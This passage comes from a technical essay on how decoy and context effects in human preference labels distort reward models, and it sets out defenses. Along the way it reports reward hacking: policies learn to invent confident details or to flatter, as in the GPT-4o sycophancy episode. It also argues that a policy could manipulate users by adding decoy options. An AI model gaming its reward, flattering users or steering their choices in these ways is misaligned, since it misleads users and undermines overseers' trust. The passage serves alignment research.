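| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

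The artifact removes about 11% of the possible gain in both rows, but drawing more responses still produces better ones. If all context effects behaved like this, a team could leave them in the reward and accept a modest loss.

### When the value falls

Now suppose the artifact is usually zero, but one response in a thousand has a feature that adds 10 to its score. Value is still normal and independent of the artifact. Best-of-16 sampling rarely draws an overrated response, and the winner's value averages 1.74. With 100 draws, it averages 2.27. With 1,000 draws, the set contains at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and an overrated response then wins however good or bad it is. The winner's average value falls to 1.37.

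In this example every overrated response gets the same bonus, so once a set contains many of them, selection among them favors value again. This recovery fails when the errors have a heavy tail (extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve), because larger and larger errors keep turning up. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, responses with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones. If error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, optimization can raise value indefinitely.

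Keeping the policy close to the original model doesn't solve the problem if the errors are heavy-tailed. The policy can stay close and still get an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely writing a hugely overrated response.

Context effects seem unlikely to create heavy tails directly. In the bread example, adding C shifts the choice between A and B by only 0.72 on the score scale. A reward model could still exaggerate the pattern in responses unlike any that annotators saw. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would greatly overrate. If a policy produced their best example 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and it would move far from the original model. They didn't search all possible text, so more extreme cases may exist.

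An artifact can do damage without a heavy tail if increasing it lowers value. Suppose each extra kneading tip in an answer about bread adds 0.5 to the artifact, because people comparing answers overrate longer lists. The first few tips help the reader, but later ones bury the important instructions, so *t* extra tips change the value by 0.5*t* − 0.1*t*².

| Extra tips | Value | Artifact | Learned score |
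|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A policy that maximizes the learned score adds five tips, which leaves the reader no better off than with none, although two or three would have helped her. The same small preference for long lists that does little harm under weak optimization cancels the whole benefit when the policy is optimized hard.

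Errors can also do harm when they average zero at every level of response quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors, with a variance of 4. The highest scores come from middling responses with large positive errors, so under hard optimization the average value of the selected response falls back towards zero. A context effect that mostly changed the scores of middling responses could have the same result.

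### Measurements of overoptimization

The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized policies against those, with both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the original model. For best-of-*n*, it followed

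$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy is from the old one. Larger reward models generally had a smaller β, which postpones the peak at *d* = α/(2β). They chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

The gold model gives each response a single fixed score, so its choices contain no context effects. The fall in quality came entirely from the smaller models imitating those choices imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people intend. On the error view, context effects are part of that mismatch, so they would add to the harm the experiment measured.

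Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from dependence between error and value, as in the kneading tips example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates how the result depends on which responses the score overrates. In its small exact model, the starting policy has a true reward of about 0.31. When the score overrates rare, poor responses, optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. When the largest error favors a response that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Stopping early would help only in the first case.

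Experiments with newer models show similar gaps between learned and gold scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by using each to select from up to 405 responses. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model selected responses with the highest learned scores and the lowest gold scores.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score leveled off rather than clearly falling. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

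They also tested what the policies had learned by asking about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, where an honest answer would be that the policy couldn't verify them. Separately, they asked ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
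| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so policies trained on it invented such details. Policies trained on the Llama reward model mostly explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The policies' tendency to accept a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed. The reward models neither penalized nor rewarded it.

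A context effect should therefore be most dangerous when it makes the learned score rise with something the policy can easily add, such as length, tips or warmth. An effect that only stops the reward model from penalizing a fault may leave the fault at its original level. However, these experiments used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and much larger models could behave differently.

### What annotators and accuracy checks miss

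Annotators may not notice when something has changed their apparent preference. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each chose the better AI response in 20 pairs and then explained some of their choices. For four of those choices, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

The workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. In 42 explanations, workers defended the swapped-in response by describing its content. In another 69, they described the response they had originally chosen but didn't report the swap, which suggests they had some memory of their original choice. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either response.

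The experiment gives a reason to doubt that annotators would notice when a decoy had influenced their choice. It also weakens the test of asking them which judgment they stand by, since people may defend a judgment they never made. But it doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Nobody secretly swaps responses in ordinary annotation, and the experiment's page didn't show the two responses together, which made the swap harder to detect. AI raters also decided which explanations counted as detection.

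Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen language models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models could reread their earlier answers, which sometimes mattered a great deal. When DeepSeek-R1's earlier answer contained its choice but no reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked better than the false claim. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the thirteen models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

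To see how bad labels affect training, Wu randomly swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. The larger model's gap halved at 32.6%. Accuracy was a weak sign of the damage, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

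A smaller gap can be harmless, though. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and a team randomly swaps 30% of the labels, A still wins 58% of the time. The gap between the scores shrinks but their order doesn't change, and best-of-*n* uses only the order. A context effect can put the less popular answer ahead, which random swaps can't do if they affect less than 50% of the labels.

Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection by a model trained on clean labels raised this score by 0.335. When half of the training labels were swapped, the improvement disappeared, although the corrupted model's own score for its choices kept rising as it chose from more responses.

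Both results at 50% are almost unavoidable. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about which response people preferred, and the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are random. The results are still a warning that a rising learned score is no evidence of improvement. They don't measure the harm from context effects, because the swaps were random. The "true" judge was itself a reward model trained on ordinary HH-RLHF labels, so any context effect in those labels would count as quality.

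### Why close pairs matter most

Context effects are likely to reverse judgments mainly when two responses are close in quality. Suppose the presence of C always shifts the choice between two responses by 0.72 in favor of the second, as in the bread example. The judgment then reverses only if the first response was ahead by less than 0.72.

| Share choosing the first answer without C | Share choosing it over the second with C |
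|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 75% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

The majority reverses only if fewer than about 67% of annotators originally preferred the first answer. The shift could also be larger for close pairs if, as Shubatt and Yang propose, decoys work by influencing people who find two options hard to compare.

Wu tested concentrated errors by swapping the labels on either the closest 30% of pairs or the clearest 30%. Swapping the closest pairs erased nearly all of what both reward models had learned, while swapping the clearest pairs left most of it intact. The smaller model's preferences differed from those of a clean model on 40% of test pairs when the closest pairs were swapped, compared with 23% when the clearest were swapped and about 20% when the same number of swaps fell at random.

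These swaps resemble a context effect more than random ones do, because they push similar pairs in a consistent direction. But they are much more severe, because they reverse every label in the chosen group, whereas C changes only some of the choices between A and B. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors on close pairs are especially harmful, but we can't infer from it how much harm a real decoy would do.

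Strong optimization makes pairs of close responses more important. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution beats the runner-up by 0.48 standard deviations on average, and the best of 100 by only 0.36. As a policy searches through more responses, the leading candidates get closer, and a smaller artifact can change which one wins. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of optimization depends more on a reward model's accuracy among high-quality responses than on its average accuracy. A team that measures accuracy on typical pairs could therefore miss a context effect that determines which excellent response wins.

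### Why more labels leave the effect in place

The artifact in the first example had a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose it consists of a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a systematic context effect with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their variances, 0.16 and 0.09, add up to 0.25. If the team collects 100 times as many labels from the same kinds of comparison sets, the random error shrinks by a factor of about ten, but the context effect stays the same.

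| Best-of-1000 with | Value | Random error | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original labels | 2.90 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 100 times as many | 3.10 | 0.005 | 0.28 |

The policy improves because random error has less influence on which responses are selected. But the selected responses reflect the context effect slightly more than before.

Experiments in which more data reduces overoptimization generally avoid this problem by design. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 80,000, the share of the gain in learned score that was not matched by a gain in gold score fell from 42% to 17% for best-of-64. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on improvement that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number raises the limit by about 41% if the policy is also allowed to move further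 from the original model. But in both cases the labels come from the same gold scores that define success. Human labels with a systematic context effect would train the reward model towards a different target.

Occasional checks could catch errors that collecting more labels doesn't remove. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score with the gold score for a random 20% of responses during training, and penalized responses whose learned score was far above the gold score. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 67% without checks. But these checks would catch a context effect only if the gold scores were free of it. A second group of annotators who see the same kinds of sets would approve the same overrated responses.

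### Feedback from real use

A team could avoid the artificial conditions of annotation by learning from the feedback of people who use the product for their own purposes. OpenAI tried to make more use of such feedback in a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

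The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

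An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this result. Suppose the primary score is *u* − 0.5*a* and the feedback score is *u* + *a*, where *a* is how much a response flatters the user beyond what helps her. If feedback has weight *w*, the combined score is

$$(1-w)(u-0.5a) + w(u+a) = u + (1.5w-0.5)\,a$$

Flattery slightly lowers the score when feedback has a weight of 30% but raises it at 40%, where hard enough training will push the policy to flatter more. OpenAI has not published the weights it used. Its explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. The explanation does fit Wang and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy would grow if a reward model gave agreement a higher score.

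The thumbs ratings came from real conversations, so the problem arose without anyone adding a decoy or placing two answers side by side. Users mostly judged one answer at a time, just after reading it. As with the padded sourdough answer, they could reward what pleased them immediately without knowing how it would serve them later. A reward that perfectly matched the judgments users made in those situations would have included this mistake.

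OpenAI also relied on user feedback to check the update before release. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, how much they used the model, and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. The results seemed to show that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback, a decision it later called wrong.

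OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice whose results users eventually see. But someone who acts on bad advice may never learn that better advice was available, and may remain satisfied with the assistant.

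## Is it safer to remove context effects or to model them?

Feedback from real use also has context effects, but they come from the user's context rather than the annotator's. A team therefore still has to decide whether the reward model should take context as an input and, if so, which context to supply during policy training.

The four main designs give different results in the earlier example. Annotators there split evenly between answers A and B, but adding D, a slightly worse version of A, raises A's share to 60%.

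| Design | What determines a response's score | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | The prompt and the response, fitted to labels from all comparison sets | 0.22, if half of the sets include D |
| Cleaned score | The prompt and the response, after the team has removed the effect of D | 0 |
| Live-context reward | The prompt, the response and whatever the user sees with it | 0 without D, 0.46 with D |
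| Fixed-context reward | The prompt, the response and a comparison set that the designer chose before training | Always 0 or always 0.46, depending on the designer's choice |

The last two designs can use the same reward model and differ only in its inputs. This matters under hard optimization because only the live-context reward lets a policy raise A's score without changing A.

### How context gets into a reward

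Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018) point out in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* that researchers use the word "context" in two ways. Someone may prefer Nicole Kidman to Penelope Cruz in dramas but Cruz to Kidman in Spanish dramas. Here the context is the genre, an extra fact about the question. In a context effect, the context is the other actors on the list.

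Pfannschmidt and colleagues later tested two kinds of model for effects of the list. One adds a correction for each other item, as described earlier. The other turns every item into numbers, averages them into a summary of the whole set, and scores each item against that summary. In their example, items *a*, *b* and *c* have the values 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, which gives *a* a score of 1.0 and *b* a score of 0.5. Replacing *c* with *d*, which has a value of 6, raises the average to 3 and swaps the scores of *a* and *b*.

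Both models did very well on artificial tasks in which the right choice depends on the set. On the task of finding the points that no other point beats on every attribute, they scored 0.94 and 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for a neural network that scored each point separately. The gap was small on real hotel searches, where the new models scored 0.18 and 0.20 and the separate scorer 0.16. Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude that their real datasets contain only limited context-dependence. If preference data are similar, modeling the comparison set may improve predictions only a little, and a team would have to weigh that gain against the risks of using such a model as a reward.

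For context in the other sense, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task in two. The system first settles on a context, such as who the reader is and what she needs, and then judges which response is better in that context. They show that the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors from the two steps:

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

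Here Δ is the true lead of one response over the other, hats mark the system's estimates, *c* is the true context and *ĉ* is the context the system inferred. Suppose a reader with an exam in five minutes would rate the long answer about bread 1 point below the short one. The model estimates a gap of 0.8 points for such a reader, but the system has wrongly guessed that she has a free evening, so it rates the long answer 0.5 points above the short one. The model's judgment contributes 0.2 points of error and the wrong guess about context contributes 1.3. Asking about her situation would therefore help this reader much more than a better reward model, which would make little difference.

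Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use context by having GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses with two contexts for each pair. The better response in one context was the worse one in the other, so models that weren't shown the context chose correctly only about half the time. When the context was given as a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time, and a small reward model trained on similar examples did so 98.5% of the time.

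The results were less reassuring in a harder test, where the researchers took ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and told the models to prefer bad responses. A model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with most of the human votes, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39% of them, the specially trained model with 52%, and the model it was based on with 65%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the results show that giving a reward model the context doesn't guarantee that its scores depend on it.

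### Learning from pairs without scores

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop scores altogether. They train a preference model, which reads two responses and returns the probability *P* that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which does as well as possible against whichever rival policy is hardest for it to beat. Game theorists call this solution a Nash equilibrium, and it closely resembles the maximal lottery discussed earlier.

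A preference model can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while no set of scores can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the motive for the line of work. With enough data, how often the team sampled a pair also doesn't affect the model's prediction for it, although it does affect fitted scores. But a model that reads only two responses can't represent the effect of a third. It would average over that effect, as a single score does, and still learn whatever people exaggerate when they compare two answers.

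During training, the rival response comes at least partly from the policy itself or an earlier version of it. The policy still gains nothing by writing weak rivals, because training rewards the response that wins and gives no credit for how weak the losing one is. Each win for one player is a loss for the other, so a policy always scores exactly 50% against itself, however good or bad its responses are.

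### What a policy gains by writing the menu

That protection disappears if the policy chooses all the options and earns a reward when the user picks a particular one. Suppose a tool suggests replies to customer service workers, and the policy earns 1 point whenever a worker picks its recommended reply, A. The policy averages 0.50 points when it shows A and B, and 0.60 when it adds D. A is no better than before, so the extra reward reflects no benefit to anyone, and the 2% of workers who pick D send a worse reply than A.

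The decoy does more harm if B was the better reply. In the table, which uses invented values, A is worth 6 to the customer, B is worth 7 and D is worth 5.

| Menu | Policy's average reward | Average value of the reply the worker sends |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 6.50 |
| A, B and D | 0.60 | 6.36 |

An accurate reward model doesn't prevent this. The live-context reward correctly predicts that workers will pick A more often when D is present, so the policy can raise A's reward by adding D. If the policy trained on an averaged or cleaned score, adding D would not change A's score.

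An assistant that gives one answer at a time has less control over which options users compare, but it writes the earlier answers that they remember. Suppose users rate an answer worth 7 as a 7 after another answer worth 7, but as an 8 after an answer worth 4. If the team rewards only the last answer in a conversation, a policy can gain a point by giving a worse answer first. If the team adds up both ratings, the worse first answer lowers the total from 7 + 7 = 14 to 4 + 8 = 12, which removes the incentive. Whether contrast leads to manipulation therefore depends partly on which answers the team rewards.

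No study reviewed here has tested these arguments by training a language model on a live-context reward and checking whether it learns to add decoys. The closest evidence is in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), in which Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained programs to steer people in simple games. They fitted a neural network to records of people's choices, trained a second program to control that network, and then used the second program on new people.

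In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. A program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It tended to reward the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to notice them. People chose the target 70% of the time. In another game, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another. They made 11.7 errors on average when the program chose the order of the shapes and 9.5 when the order was random.

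Steering worked better with an accurate model of people. The program trained on human data pushed the simulated people to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a program trained against a standard learning algorithm instead. A team that models context effects more accurately may therefore also make it easier to train programs to exploit them.

The same method can also benefit people. In an investment game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one program to earn as much as possible from its partner and another to make the two players' earnings equal, and both moved people's behavior in the intended direction. The results come from games with tiny stakes and many repetitions, in which the programs controlled rewards or the order of events. They show that a program can use a model of people's choices to learn to steer them, but not how well a text policy could steer people with decoys.

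### What can go wrong when a team removes an effect

A cleaned score gives the policy no reason to add D, but the team has to know what to remove. In the bread example, C moves the choice between A and B by 0.72 towards B, so a team could add 0.72 to A's lead whenever C was on the screen. The table shows what happens if the team misjudges the effect when making this correction. In every row, 60% of annotators prefer A when they see only A and B.

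| Actual effect of C | A's share against B with C present | A's share after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 towards B | 42% | 60% |
| 0.36 towards B | 51% | 68% |
| None | 60% | 76% |
| 0.72 towards A | 76% | 86% |

The correction works perfectly in the first row and helps slightly in the second. In the last two, it makes the reward worse than leaving the labels alone would. The last row is a real possibility, because Liu and Trueblood found that a decoy sometimes repels people from the option it resembles.

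*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this kind of risk in systems that infer what people want from their actions, using a model of how people choose. It proves that the model can be almost exactly right about every action in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof places the model's small errors at precisely the actions that appear in the data, a case that Hong and colleagues describe as adversarial and unlikely in practice.

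They also prove a more encouraging result. It assumes, roughly, that if raising the value of an option has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. The expected error then satisfies

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where θ* and θ̃ are the rewards inferred with the true and the assumed model of people, and the right-hand side measures how far apart those models' predictions are. The constant *c* says how sharply the likelihood of people's behavior responds to the reward. As long as *c* isn't tiny, a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. In simulated tasks, and with recordings of people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

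These results concern people's actions, so applying them to comparisons is an extrapolation. But the Bradley–Terry formula shows why *c* matters. If a correction is wrong by one percentage point and turns a 50% share into 51%, the estimated lead changes by 0.04. If it turns 98% into 99%, the lead changes by 0.70, almost 18 times as much. The same small error in the model of annotators therefore distorts the scores far more when one response is clearly better. It won't reverse the order of those two responses, but it could change how they rank against others.

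A wrong model of people can be worse than none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as shortsightedness and excessive optimism, and measured how well a system could infer what they wanted. When the system treated systematically irrational people as rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. It did better than under that assumption when it knew the type of irrationality, even without knowing its exact strength.

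When the system correctly modeled how people were irrational, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make their preferences easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In one example, a farsighted driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, but a shortsighted driver who likes speed reveals her preference by starting to overtake.

Chan and colleagues studied errors in planning, but a decoy could be informative in the same way. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B, and the team knows that C moves her judgment by 0.72 towards B. Her preference for A is probably stronger than 0.72 if she still chooses A when C appears, and probably weaker if she switches. A team that never shows C, or throws away her judgments when it does, learns only that she prefers A. This is a reason to model the effect while learning what annotators want, even if the policy's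 reward never includes it. Doing so requires knowing the size of the shift, and the table shows what happens when the team gets it wrong.

Removing context effects can also remove something that users rely on. Suppose 60% of customers want a refund and 40% want an exchange, and only the worker knows which. The tool has three good replies about refunds and one about exchanges. Each refund reply suits 60% of cases and the exchange reply suits 40%, so a tool that scores replies separately and shows the top three will show only refund replies. Replacing one of them with the exchange reply would give every worker something she could send. The exchange reply is valuable because of the other replies shown with it, and a context-free score can't represent that.

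### Keeping the context out of the policy's reach

A fixed-context reward keeps the information in the context without paying the policy to change it. Before training starts, the designer chooses one or more comparison sets *S* and a weight *q*₀ for each, and every response then gets the score

$$R_{\text{fixed}}(x,y) = \sum_S q_0(S)\,r(x,y,S)$$

Adding D to the user's screen doesn't change this sum, because the sum covers only the designer's sets, and D is in those only if the designer put it there. For the policy, the result is an ordinary context-free score. Unlike the averaged score, it uses weights the designer chose, for example to match how often users face each set. Pitis and colleagues use the same kind of sum to combine different purposes a user might have.

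The designer's choice of sets still determines whether A or B comes first in the bread example. Reference responses also need to be good enough to make the comparison difficult. Munos and colleagues trained summarization policies against several opponents and had PaLM 2, an older Google model, judge the results. A policy trained only against the fixed initial model beat that model 94% of the time. A policy trained against a mixture of the initial model and itself beat the initial model 98% of the time and the other policy 84% of the time.

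A likely reason is that once a policy beats a weak rival almost every time, further improvements hardly change its reward. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods individually and weren't trying to show that one is better. Still, the comparison is a reason not to choose a reference set once and keep it for years. A policy might also learn the quirks of its references. For instance, if none of them has headings, a response with headings may always stand out.

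If a team updates the references with the policy's own responses, the policy again influences the preference data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a policy's outputs can skew the preference data that later trains it. The team could instead draw new references from other models or human writers.

Another defense lets the policy respond to the real context but removes the reward for changing it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a person standing on a short path. An agent can take a longer path for a smaller reward, or push the person into the river and take the short one. Ordinary training teaches it to push. The researchers therefore mark the person's position as a "delicate" part of the situation and calculate rewards as if the agent's actions couldn't change it. The agent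 then takes the long path when someone is in the way, but can still take the short one when it's clear.

A team could also treat the comparison set as delicate. When the policy adds D, the team would calculate the reward from the picks it expects when only A and B are shown, so the policy would earn 0.50 with or without D. But if a user has already seen a poor draft, the policy could still take that draft into account when writing the next one.

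This defense has two gaps. The policy no longer gains by adding D, but it doesn't lose either, so it may still add decoys by accident. And if the whole menu is delicate, the policy has no reason to add the useful reply about exchanges. For a tool that writes menus, it may be better to reward the policy for how well the reply the worker sends serves the customer. Adding the exchange reply would then raise the reward, but adding the decoy would not. The team would have to measure that outcome, though, which is harder than counting picks. The grid example is a demonstration in a toy world, and the application to comparison sets is an untested argument.

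### Hedging across contexts and optimizing less

A team that doesn't know which context to trust could score each response in several contexts and favor responses that do well in all of them. In this invented example, two answers get scores in two contexts.

| Answer | Side by side | Alone | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine items | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Five items | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

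The average favors the longer answer and the lowest score favors the shorter one. The shorter, more cautious choice is probably right for tips on kneading but wrong for drug interactions, where readers can't tell what is missing. Taking the lowest score protects against a response that exploits a single context, but it can also make the result depend on the context in which annotators know the least.

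A team could use Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model, which gives each response a range of scores, to find where such disagreement exists. Pitis and colleagues object that a range doesn't reveal the hidden context. If a user needs the short answer today and the long one tomorrow, a range of scores doesn't help the policy choose between them. Being cautious where scores vary also doesn't help with an artifact that appears in every context the team tried.

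The last defense is to optimize less, usually by adding a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Munos and colleagues include this penalty in their game because a preference model may be most accurate for responses like those it was trained on. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalty also ensures the game has only one equilibrium.

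A penalty reduces manipulation but doesn't remove the reward for it. Suppose the original model includes a decoy in 1% of its menus, and a decoy raises the policy's reward by 0.10. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of writing a decoy, initially 1 to 99, by *e*^(0.10/β).

| Penalty strength β | Menus with a decoy after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

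A strong penalty keeps the decoy rare, but it also keeps rare any uncommon improvement worth the same 0.10, because the penalty is the same whether a reply gains by being better or by being better placed. Munos and colleagues' comparison of policies doesn't test how varying the penalty affects manipulation, so the case for this defense rests on the arithmetic and on general evidence about overoptimization.

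Safety seems to depend less on whether a team removes or models a context effect than on whether the policy can change the context that determines its reward. A live-context reward seems reasonable for facts the policy can't influence, such as the deadline a user states in her first message. It is risky for anything the policy writes, including the other options on a menu and its own earlier answers. A fixed-context reward is safer there, and even an averaged score with a modest bias may do less harm than a precise reward that the policy can raise by adding decoys. A team that prefers to remove context effects from its scores should first measure those effects in its own annotators.

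| Design | Who controls the context | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | The team's sampling schedule, and the policy if its responses fill the comparison sets | The mixture of sets decides which response wins | Experiments with simulated annotators (Xu and colleagues; Maura-Rivero and colleagues); argument that real decoys do the same |
| Cleaned score | Nobody during training, but the team's estimate of the effect shapes the score | A wrong correction adds error, and the score misses what responses are worth together | Proofs, and experiments on people's actions (Hong and colleagues); experiments with simulated people (Chan and colleagues); argument that both apply to comparison sets |
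| Live-context reward | The user and the policy | The policy earns more by changing the menu than by improving the response | Experiments on steering people in simple games (Dezfouli and colleagues); argument that a text policy would learn to use decoys |
| Fixed-context reward | The designer | The reference set is weak, outdated or unlike real use | One experiment with an AI judge, in which a fixed rival gave worse results (Munos and colleagues); argument that fixing the set removes the reward for manipulation |
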